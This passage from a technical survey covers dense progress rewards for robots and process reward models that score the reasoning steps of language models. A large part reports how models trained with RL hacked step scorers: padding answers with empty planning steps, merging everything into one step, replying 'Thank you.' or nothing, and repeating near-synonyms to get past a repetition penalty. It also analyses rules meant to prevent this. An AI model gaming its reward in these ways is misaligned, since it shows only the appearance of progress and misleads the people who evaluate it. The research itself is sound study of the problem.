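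Chen and colleagues say that their reward can favour long, high-scoring attempts that never finish, and that the correction does not remove this incentive. Their policies still learned to finish many tasks, probably because training started from imitation and stopped after 200,000 moves, long before the policies could find the behaviour the reward favours most. If so, more training might make them worse.

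ReWiND also rewards the current level of estimated progress, but adds a bonus for success. At this discount, the bonus would have to be about 79 before finishing immediately earned more than holding the estimate at 0.8. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards each completed step only once to avoid the same incentive to wait.

Rewarding the robot for changes in estimated progress makes the estimator's mistakes less dangerous, but the mistakes still slow learning. Suppose the robot drops an object when its estimated progress is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the estimate correctly falls to 0.1, the robot receives a reward of −0.401. If the estimate wrongly rises to 0.52, the robot receives about 0.015. The error cancels over the whole attempt, but an unskilled policy responds mostly to the immediate reward.

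The two systems have not been compared directly. Nie and colleagues tested Event2Reward on 40 simulated tasks, where it raised average success from 44.4% with the task reward alone to 62.5%. Robometer, a competing estimator, did worse than the task reward alone on two of the four groups of tasks. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Event2Reward reached 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, against 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for the task reward alone. Adapting the estimator to each task required five successful and five flawed attempts, and a person needed about a minute to mark the flawed ones.

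Event2Reward uses only the first image and a short stretch of recent ones, so it could easily miss a prerequisite that the robot skipped much earlier. RoboLongR's memory addresses that problem. A designer could presumably add the change in RoboLongR's estimate to a real success reward, which would remove the incentive to wait.

As with any potential, the difference has to include the discount. A plain difference, p′ − p, equals

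(γp′ − p) + (1 − γ)p′

so at a discount of 0.99 it contains a payment of 1% of the level. That restores some of the incentive to sit at a high estimate, though at a hundredth of the strength. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use the name "semantic trap" for dense rewards that lead a robot to value intermediate progress above the task. They pay discounted changes to avoid it.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

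*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's progress by finding the part of one reference demonstration that best matches the robot's latest frames. If the match is too weak, the estimate stays where it was. The robot receives a reward of 1 only when the estimate reaches a new high, so returning to an earlier point earns nothing. But a large advance earns no more than a small one, so a robot that skips ahead receives less total reward than one that passes through every part of the reference.

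One paper compared several estimators on one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth, giving reward for each new high in estimated progress. The failed attempt earned 50% as much reward as the successful one with the paper's own estimator, and 82% to 97% as much with four others. When the paper's estimator ran without its check on the match, the failed attempt earned 189% as much. A single pair of attempts is thin evidence, but it shows how much reward an estimator can give to a failure.

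Robo-Dopamine tests for unfamiliar states by estimating progress twice, once from the starting image and once from the goal image. The two estimates tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in new ones, so the system gives an update less weight when they disagree.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, limit the damage by letting discrete stages dominate the reward. Their system, STDR, divides a task into K stages. If k is the number of the current stage, counting from 0, and p is the estimated progress within it, the reward is

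k/K + p/K

With three stages, the reward in the first stage cannot exceed 1/3, however much the estimator overestimates the robot's progress within it. The robot earns more only if a separate classifier labels it as being in a later stage.

When recent images differ too much from its training data, STDR resets the stage to the first. Within a stage, as the scene becomes less familiar, it shifts from its usual progress estimate to that of the most similar expert moments, and beyond a set distance it counts progress as zero. For grasping tasks, it also blocks the next stage until another small network detects a firm grip. Without this check, robots moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

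With STDR, robots pulled a cube to a target in 95.9% of trials, about as often as with a reward written by hand from exact positions. When the task was picking up a cube, they succeeded in 63.2% of trials with STDR and 96.1% with the hand-written reward. STDR suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order. Because it rewards the level of progress, a robot can still collect more reward by waiting in a late stage than by succeeding, if success ends the attempt. A fallback that gives little reward in unfamiliar states will also discourage a good method that the demonstrators never used.

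*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) retrains the estimator during reinforcement learning. The estimator compares the current image with the starting and goal images, and outputs a progress estimate and its uncertainty. It learns the usual time-based progress from expert videos. On the policy's own attempts, training pushes the estimator's output towards zero progress and high uncertainty. This technique, called *adversarial push-back*, had appeared earlier in PROGRESSOR. The robot's reward is the discounted change in the estimate.

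In an ablation on closing a window, removing the push-back substantially lowered success. The full system beat the best competing method by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on its three main test tasks. Push-back also has a drawback similar to that of RoboLongR's correction, but it affects more attempts, because ProgAgent lowers scores for every attempt, including successful ones, while RoboLongR lowers them only after repeated failures. As the policy improves and its attempts come to resemble the expert's, the two training signals push the estimate for the same scene in opposite directions, and the designer has to balance them by hand.

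## What a score for a reasoning step measures

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, given the problem and the steps so far. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used in training. A label can record whether the step is correct, how likely a model is to reach the right answer from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

Suppose a model has to work out how many diagonals a regular decagon has. The answer is 35, and before writing anything the model has a 50% chance of getting it. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

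| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A decagon has 10 corners. | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. We can list the diagonals and count them one by one. | Yes | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3. Each corner has 7 diagonals, because it has none to itself or its two neighbours. | Yes | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 4. The total is 10 × 7 ÷ 2, because half of these lines fall outside the decagon. | No | 0.95 | +0.15 |
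| 5. 10 × 7 ÷ 2 = 35. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 4 gives a false reason for halving. Every diagonal of a regular decagon lies inside it, and the product is halved because 10 × 7 counts each diagonal from both ends. But the formula is right, so a model that continues from here almost always answers 35. A scorer trained on correctness should reject the step, while one trained on either measure of success would reward it. Step 2 is true but scores low on both measures of success, because it is easy to lose count. The last two columns also differ on step 5, which has the highest chance of success but raises it very little.

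Step 4 does no harm if the designer only needs the number, but it is the worst line in the solution for a pupil who is going to learn from it.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a wrong step. In one example, a model correctly found that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total for two days.

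Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer picked the answer:

| Training | Choice of answer | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human working | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reward for the final answer only | Scorer trained on outcomes | 12.4% | 16.6% |
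| Imitation of human working | Scorer trained on outcomes | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of human working | Scorer trained on steps | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, but more of those answers had faulty working behind them. Raters found faulty working behind 19.8% of the right answers from training on final answers alone, but this measurement is noisy. The figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to call a step wrong, and 31.7% if one was enough.

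The scorer trained on outcomes reduced trace error surprisingly well. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer.

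Human labels sometimes measure more than correctness. The annotators in this experiment had to mark the first step that was either incorrect or would have to be undone for the model to reach the right solution. The second condition concerns success, so even a true statement could meet it.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected human labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels that rate steps as good, neutral or bad in solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. To test a scorer trained on these labels, they sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and selected the one it scored highest. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 70% for a majority vote. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison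 with matched data, and the step scorer again did better. They did not use the scorer to train the model that generated the solutions.

Correctness labels can come from software as well as from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a scorer for ordinary mathematical prose.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is expensive, especially when the problems are hard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling, and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A model called the *completer* finishes the solution N times from the step in question, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step then gets one of two labels:

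soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

With eight continuations, step 2 of the decagon solution would get a soft label of about 0.30. Its hard label would be 1 about 94% of the time, since one successful continuation is enough. The false step 4 would get a hard label of 1 almost every time.

Wang and colleagues checked the method against 160 steps they labelled by hand. Hard labels based on four continuations matched the human labels on 86% of the steps, but agreement fell with more continuations. If one continuation in ten recovers from a wrong step, that step has a 34% chance of being labelled good with four continuations and a 97% chance with 32. Soft labels avoid this problem and came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, although scorers trained on the two kinds of label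 performed about equally well.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces it with a binary search for the first error. The method samples continuations from the middle of a failed solution, then repeats this in the second half if any succeed or in the first half if none do. With eight continuations each time, a 32-step solution takes about 40 continuations instead of 256. The search can still miss an error if the completer often recovers from it.

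Wang and colleagues also used their scorer as a reward. PPO with a reward after each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. PPO with a scorer that judged only the whole solution raised it to 31.3%.

### Progress, and whose progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change in the chance of success. If Q is the chance that the solution ends correctly after a given step, the reward for step h is

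A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) − Q(s_{h−1}, a_{h−1})

which is the advantage of the step. Their first argument concerns search, in which a program keeps only the most promising partial solutions and extends them. In their example, ranking by Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20, because the first step started from a better position.

It also matters which model's chance of success is measured. Policy-gradient training already estimates the learner's own advantages, so adding them again makes the updates larger without changing their direction. And if the learner almost always fails, its chance of success barely moves from step to step. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second policy μ, the *prover*, and credit each step with

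Q^π(s_h, a_h) + αA^μ(s_h, a_h)

where π is the learner and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover must not be too strong either. If the learner merely restates the question, a very capable prover can still solve the problem, just as it could before, so it detects no difference between an empty step and a useful one. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the learner try K times and count a success if any try is right. This turns a chance q into 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises the learner's own chance from 0.10 to 0.30:

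| Tries, K | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

On a harder problem, where the step raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03, 32 tries would distinguish the states before and after the step better than four would. In search experiments with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, four tries worked better than two or 32. A prover can be weaker than the learner, as long as it distinguishes the learner's steps and does not rank them very differently than the learner does. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover worked best for both a 2B and a 9B learner.

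Earlier automatic step scorers had improved on outcome scorers by only 1% to 2% when used as rewards. The two Gemma models trained with progress rewards finished more than 7 percentage points above the same models trained on outcomes alone, and needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples to match them.

Setlur and colleagues relate their reward to potential-based shaping, but their reward lacks shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee requires each step to get credit for all later changes in the potential as well as its own, and their reward credits a step only for its own change. This lets the prover's assessment guide the learner, but a poor prover can also lead it away from the best policy.

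A progress reward still gives credit for the false step 4. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they use step rewards to find correct answers, and a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach them.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores without labelling any steps. It trains a copy of a language model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and defines the reward for a whole solution through the ratio of two probabilities. For a single step, the same formula gives

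reward = β log [ π_θ(step) / π_ref(step) ]

where π_θ is the trained copy, π_ref is the original model and β is a constant. Both probabilities depend on the text before the step. If β is 0.05 and training has made the step twice as likely, the reward is 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035.

The step rewards add up to the reward for the whole solution, which is trained to fit the outcome labels, so the running total acts as a forecast of the outcome. Each step's reward is the change in that forecast, so of the three meanings it is closest to progress. The scorer was trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, and adding step-level labels did not improve it further.

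PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), updates such a scorer during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a loop in which the policy writes several answers to each problem and a check grades the results. The grades are used to update the scorer, which then rewards each token. The algorithm combines these rewards with the outcome reward and compares each answer with the others in its group. Starting from a 7B Qwen model, PRIME improved average performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the model after supervised training. That figure includes any improvement the outcome reward would have produced alone.

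### Where one step ends

All these scores depend on how the solution is divided into steps. If steps 2 and 3 of the decagon solution were one step, its progress would be +0.30 and the score would no longer show the unhelpful detour. If steps 3 and 4 were one step, the correct count of 7 diagonals would be labeled "wrong" along with the false reason. The changes in the chance of success still add up to the same total however the solution is divided.

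Most systems treat a line break as the boundary between reasoning steps. In training, the policy receives each step's reward at the step's last token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Using line breaks makes the boundaries depend on the model that writes the solution, and models differ a lot in where they break lines. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions consisted of many short, logically incomplete fragments, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones, so that annotators could apply one standard.

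Other methods divide the reasoning differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that score every token, merge neighbouring steps or place boundaries according to the model's confidence. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) keeps splitting steps until each contains one minimal deduction. Small steps make it easier to locate an error but require more judgements, each of which may be wrong.

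### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests scorers on correctness, using 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. A scorer has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier mathematics, counts every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong. PRMBench, according to *GPRM* (2026), requires scorers to find the first error and all later ones.

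The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A scorer that approves everything gets 0. One that is right about 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the flawed ones gets 55. The results in 2024 included:

| Scorer | Grade school (GSM8K) | Olympiad level (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on sampled labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
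| Qwen 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find the error | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find the error | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Two years ago, a general reasoning model was already good at judging reasoning steps, though it had not been trained to score them. It could reason at length before judging a step, while the trained scorers judged each one immediately.

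Several papers try to make smaller scorers better or cheaper to train. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports F1 scores 8 to 14 points above those of a prompted judge, without using human labels. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with large-scale step supervision still had the best overall score. Small general models remain unreliable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), two models with 7 and 24 billion parameters located the first error in 32% to 52% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set. Guessing by position would have located it in about 20%.

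The human labels in ProcessBench are not perfect either. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and reference solutions, yet ProcessBench discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions it kept for Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators all agreed only 48% of the time.

In ProcessBench, annotators also found wrong steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, 18.8% of those from MATH and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the rates may be different for newer ones. But a method that labels steps by whether they lead to a correct answer will label many of these wrong steps as correct, and more of them on harder problems.

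*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on sampled labels, on another model's judgements and on human labels from PRM800K. The scorer trained on sampled labels was the best at choosing among eight finished answers and the worst at finding the first error, although it had the most training data. The scorer trained on human labels had the opposite rankings on the two tasks. Part of the difference may arise because the scorers were trained on different solutions, but the results are also what one would expect if sampled labels measure the chance of success and human labels measure correctness.

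### Choosing answers and training on the score

A scorer that is good at choosing among finished answers may not be safe to train against. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scorers with good step labels often beat outcome scorers at selection and search. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

When a scorer chooses among eight answers, only its mistakes on those eight matter. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Such an answer will appear among the eight on about 0.08% of problems. A training run that samples a million answers will include about a hundred of them, and each time the algorithm will make similar answers more likely. Selecting from a large pool can have the same problem. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, 7B scorers tended to choose worse answers as the number of candidates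 grew, while 70B scorers chose better ones.

Choosing the best of eight answers also depends only on how the scorer ranks them. If the scorer overrates a wordy style by the same amount in all eight, its choice does not change. But a policy trained on those scores can raise its reward by becoming wordier.

Pan and colleagues also note the problem already seen with robots, that a policy in training drifts away from the examples used to train its scorer. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on 500 MATH problems. Before reinforcement learning, the Math-Shepherd scorer's choice among 256 answers was right 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After the policy had trained with step rewards, both were more accurate, but the vote was now ahead, at 42.3% to the scorer's 41.1%. Wang and colleagues think their original scorer was too weak for the stronger policy.

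Training on step scores can still work. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the policy surpassed the prover within a few updates, but a fixed scorer of the prover's progress kept helping. PRIME addresses this drift by retraining its scorer on the policy's latest answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a harder case, in which the policy finds a systematic flaw in the scorer and learns to exploit it.

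## How models exploit step scores, and ways of adding them up

The obvious way to turn step scores into a return is to sum them and add the reward for the final answer. Every extra step with a positive score then increases the return. Suppose a right answer has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, while a wrong answer has 40 filler steps that score 0.3 each. If the reward for being right is 1, the right answer totals 4.5 and the wrong one 12. Raising that reward to 5 brings the right answer to 8.5, which is still less than 12.

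### Empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, made the first close study of what a language model learns from such a sum. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. A right answer earned 5, and each step also earned its score of at most 1. Training on final answers alone raised accuracy on the MATH test set from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and kept falling.

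The answers had become much longer, and most of their steps were empty. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and similar steps without carrying them out, and these scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Those scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the return, which reached 146. Since no step can score more than 1, the answer must have had more than 140 steps.

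The scorer's training helps explain why it gives empty steps high scores. Gao and colleagues trained it on Math-Shepherd's hard labels, which mark a step "correct" if at least one of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer. An empty step leaves a promising solution just as likely to succeed, so it usually gets that label.

They also tested two common remedies for padding: dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step. They padded a solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of its last sentence. With enough copies of the last sentence, both remedies gave the padded version a higher return than the original.

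Padding also occurs outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that limit what the step scores can add. Let rₖ be the score of step k in an answer with K steps. The first rule, Clip, uses a threshold η:

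reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the total, and a step that scores below it subtracts the shortfall. The total can never be positive, so a model gains nothing by adding steps. With a threshold of 0.8, the four-step answer loses nothing, while each filler step at 0.3 subtracts 0.5, for a total of −20.

The second rule, Delta, subtracts the score of the following step:

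- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ for the last step but one
- 0 for the last step, which has the final reward to guide it

The four-step answer receives 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The total is 0.9, the score of its first step, because the others cancel:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + rₖ₋₁ = r₁, where k is the last step

Adding up the rewards from any later step except the last likewise leaves that step's own score. The 40 filler steps therefore add up to 0.3, and 400 of them would too. Delta thus leaves the first score, which the model can influence. Potential-based shaping instead subtracts the previous score from the current one, and leaves no such surplus.

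The results below are for the 1.5B model on MATH after five passes through the problems, except those for summed scores, which had to be measured after one pass, before the model got even worse.

| Reward | Most likely answer correct | Sampled answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Final answer and summed scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
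| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but the gain over using the final reward alone was small. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, Clip and Delta together raised the accuracy of the most likely answer by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on five and lowered it by 0.4 points on the sixth. With 5,000 test problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of sampled answers rose on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the models probably learned a little from the step scores.

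### Judging an answer by its worst step

When developers use a scorer to choose among finished answers, they often rank each answer by its lowest step score, on the reasoning that one bad step ruins an argument. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply the same idea to training. In their method, PURE, the return from step t of an answer with n steps depends on the worst step, w:

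Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to the worst one share its score, since they led to it. Later steps get nothing. To implement this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the ordinary sum of these new rewards approaches the minimum step score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the four-step answer gets 0.85 instead of the exact minimum, 0.8.

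In one wrong answer from their training run, the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Under summation, the returns from the planning steps are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the return from the first wrong step is −1.07. Training therefore makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. Under the minimum rule, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

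Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 64 problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at update 25, even when the model was also rewarded for final answers. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they used the minimum step score instead, training remained stable for more than 200 updates, and it needed about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

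Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed hacking but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the reward from the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and every run that used step scores alone showed a similar pattern. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to stabilise training. This combination also gave the best result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 53.3%, against 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for final answers alone.

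Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark on which the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. The combination also came first with the two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it seems to help, though by less than the headline figure.

### Three exploits and a collapse

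Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the scores. One was to plan without solving, which adding up the step scores encourages. In their example, the model responds to a trigonometry problem with seven headings, the last of which is for combining the results into a final value, but it never calculates anything.

Another exploit was to write the whole solution as one step. The scorer treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. The cause was the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts from rewards to get advantages. An early version subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Suppose the other answers average 0.2 per step, and two answers each have a total reward of 0.8. The one with a single step ends up with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the one with eight steps ends up with 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.8. A baseline that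 doesn't depend on the number of steps removed this incentive.

The third exploit was to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the problem and the text so far, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow, and it gives these openings high scores. A harmless one-line answer also has no bad step to lower its minimum score. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with such scorers unless some problems have known answers.

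The survey by Yang and colleagues repeats the claim that summing step scores is a primary cause of reward hacking. Summation explains the first exploit well, but the other two arose under the minimum rule, which gave models a reason to write too few steps instead of too many.

Checking against known answers didn't always prevent a collapse either. In another run, with the step scores at double weight, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive answers no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition measure didn't detect.

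### Leaving the ranking to the final result

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two methods from reward shaping so that step scores cannot change which answers are best. The simpler one is a new version of their earlier method GRM. It subtracts the average step score of the answer from each of its steps:

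reward for step k = rₖ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

The four-step answer has an average of 0.875, so its steps earn 0.025, 0.025, −0.075 and 0.025. These add up to zero, as they would for an answer of any length. The total return therefore equals the reward for the final result, so the step rewards cannot change the ranking by final result.

The other method, ADOPS, corrects the step rewards only where they would upset the ranking. Let G be the total of the step rewards from a given point in an answer, and let U be the largest such total that an optimal policy obtains from there, or zero if that is negative. A right final answer earns 1. The correction is

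- min(0, 1 + U − G − ε) if the answer is wrong
- max(0, U − G) if the answer is right

where ε is a small positive number. It lowers the step rewards of a wrong answer to at most 1 + U − ε, and raises those of a right answer to at least U. With the 1 for being right, a right answer has at least 1 + U, so it always stays ahead.

To see how often step scores upset the ranking, Forbes and colleagues analysed an existing dataset, VersaPRM. It holds about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions, with a label of 1 or −1 for each line of reasoning. They did not train a model. For each question, they checked whether the answers with the highest total return were the right ones:

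| Rule | Right and at the top | Right but below the top (false negative) | Wrong but at the top (false positive) | Wrong and below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM or ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The zeros follow from the algebra, so the table mainly shows how large the problem is for the other two rules. Those figures need careful reading because a right answer counts as a false negative whenever another right answer has a higher total. This explains much of the 44.8% for summation, because right answers vary in length.

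Delta's 13.5% may also sound worse than it is. If a wrong answer scores higher than every right answer to the same question, each of those right answers is a false negative, and Delta has hardly any false negatives. So many of its false positives probably come from questions for which the data contain no right answer. For those questions, Delta scores some wrong answers higher than others, while GRM scores them all the same. Whether this harms training depends on whether the higher-scored wrong answers are closer to being right.

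### The same two answers under each rule

Filler can score well above 0.3. The empty planning steps in the study by Gao and colleagues scored above 0.9, so the table below adds a second wrong answer, with 40 filler steps that score 0.95 each. A correct answer earns 1 under every rule, and Clip's threshold is 0.8. For ADOPS, the four-step answer counts as the best available, and the correction applies to the answer as a whole.

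| Rule | Right answer, 4 steps | Wrong answer, 40 steps at 0.3 | Wrong answer, 40 steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 12 | 38 |
| Average | 1.88 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Clip | 1 | −20 | 0 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| GRM | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADOPS | 4.5 | just under 4.5 | just under 4.5 |

Only the sum ranks a wrong answer first. The other rules avoid this largely because of the reward for being right. Without it, the right answer would score 0.88 under the average, 0.9 under Delta and 0.8 under the minimum, all below the high-scoring filler's 0.95. Clip and GRM would produce a tie at zero. This makes it less surprising that having known answers for just a tenth of the problems helped PURE so much.

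The model can also exploit each rule. Under the average, it can raise its total by adding steps that score higher than the rest of the answer. PURE's softened minimum has the same weakness to a lesser degree. At a temperature of 0.1, adding 40 steps at 0.98 to the four-step answer would raise its total from 0.85 to 0.95. A serious error with a negative score would still dominate the result, so padding can hide only mild flaws.

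Clip encourages the model to leave out steps. Suppose a correct, useful but unusual step scores 0.6, and including it lowers the total reward by 0.2. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the model gets more reward on average by omitting the step, unless the omission lowers its chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a reward of 5 for a right answer, as Gao and colleagues used, that figure falls to 4 points.

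Delta gives extra weight to the first step. If a bland first step that restates the problem scores 0.2 more than a bold one that makes real progress, that advantage is worth the same 20 points of success, or 4 at the higher reward. A subtler problem arises because training algorithms usually credit a step only with rewards that arrive from that step onward. Under Delta, each step is credited with its own score plus the final reward, except the last step, which gets only the final reward. Adding another high-scoring step therefore looks better than stopping, although the total for the answer is the same either way. Delta subtracts the matching amount from the previous step's reward, so the deduction doesn't count against the choice to continue.

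GRM has a related weakness. Suppose the steps of a wrong answer score 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Subtracting the average of 0.6 gives −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to zero. But the return from the third step onward is 0.6, and it would approach 1.2 if the model added many more steps at 0.9. An algorithm that ignores earlier rewards could therefore teach the model to pad the end of an answer that began badly. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless only when later steps cannot affect them, and here every later step changes the average that is subtracted from them. If the algorithm instead credits each step with the total for the whole answer, the step scores cancel and have no effect on training. Finding out how much this matters in practice would require training a model with GRM.

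ADOPS rewards a right answer more than padding, but only by ε. Suppose a right answer earns 4.5, an honest but wrong attempt earns 2.5 from its steps, and the model's honest attempts are right half the time. An honest attempt then earns 3.5 on average, while padding reliably earns almost 4.5. Padding remains the better choice until the model is almost certain to be right. As with the opening bonus for the drawer, a reward can have the correct optimum and still trap a learner that is far from it.

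### Giving the scorer a smaller job

Several methods from 2026 rely less on the step scores. *Save the Good Prefix* uses them only to locate the first mistake in a wrong answer, which is what benchmarks such as ProcessBench test. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. The text before that step gets a reward of 0.5, a right answer gets 1, and everything else gets 0.

Among 3,000 wrong answers sampled during training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct part made up 34% of the answer on average. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 continuations from each failed attempt gave the model up to 1,024 more tries per problem.

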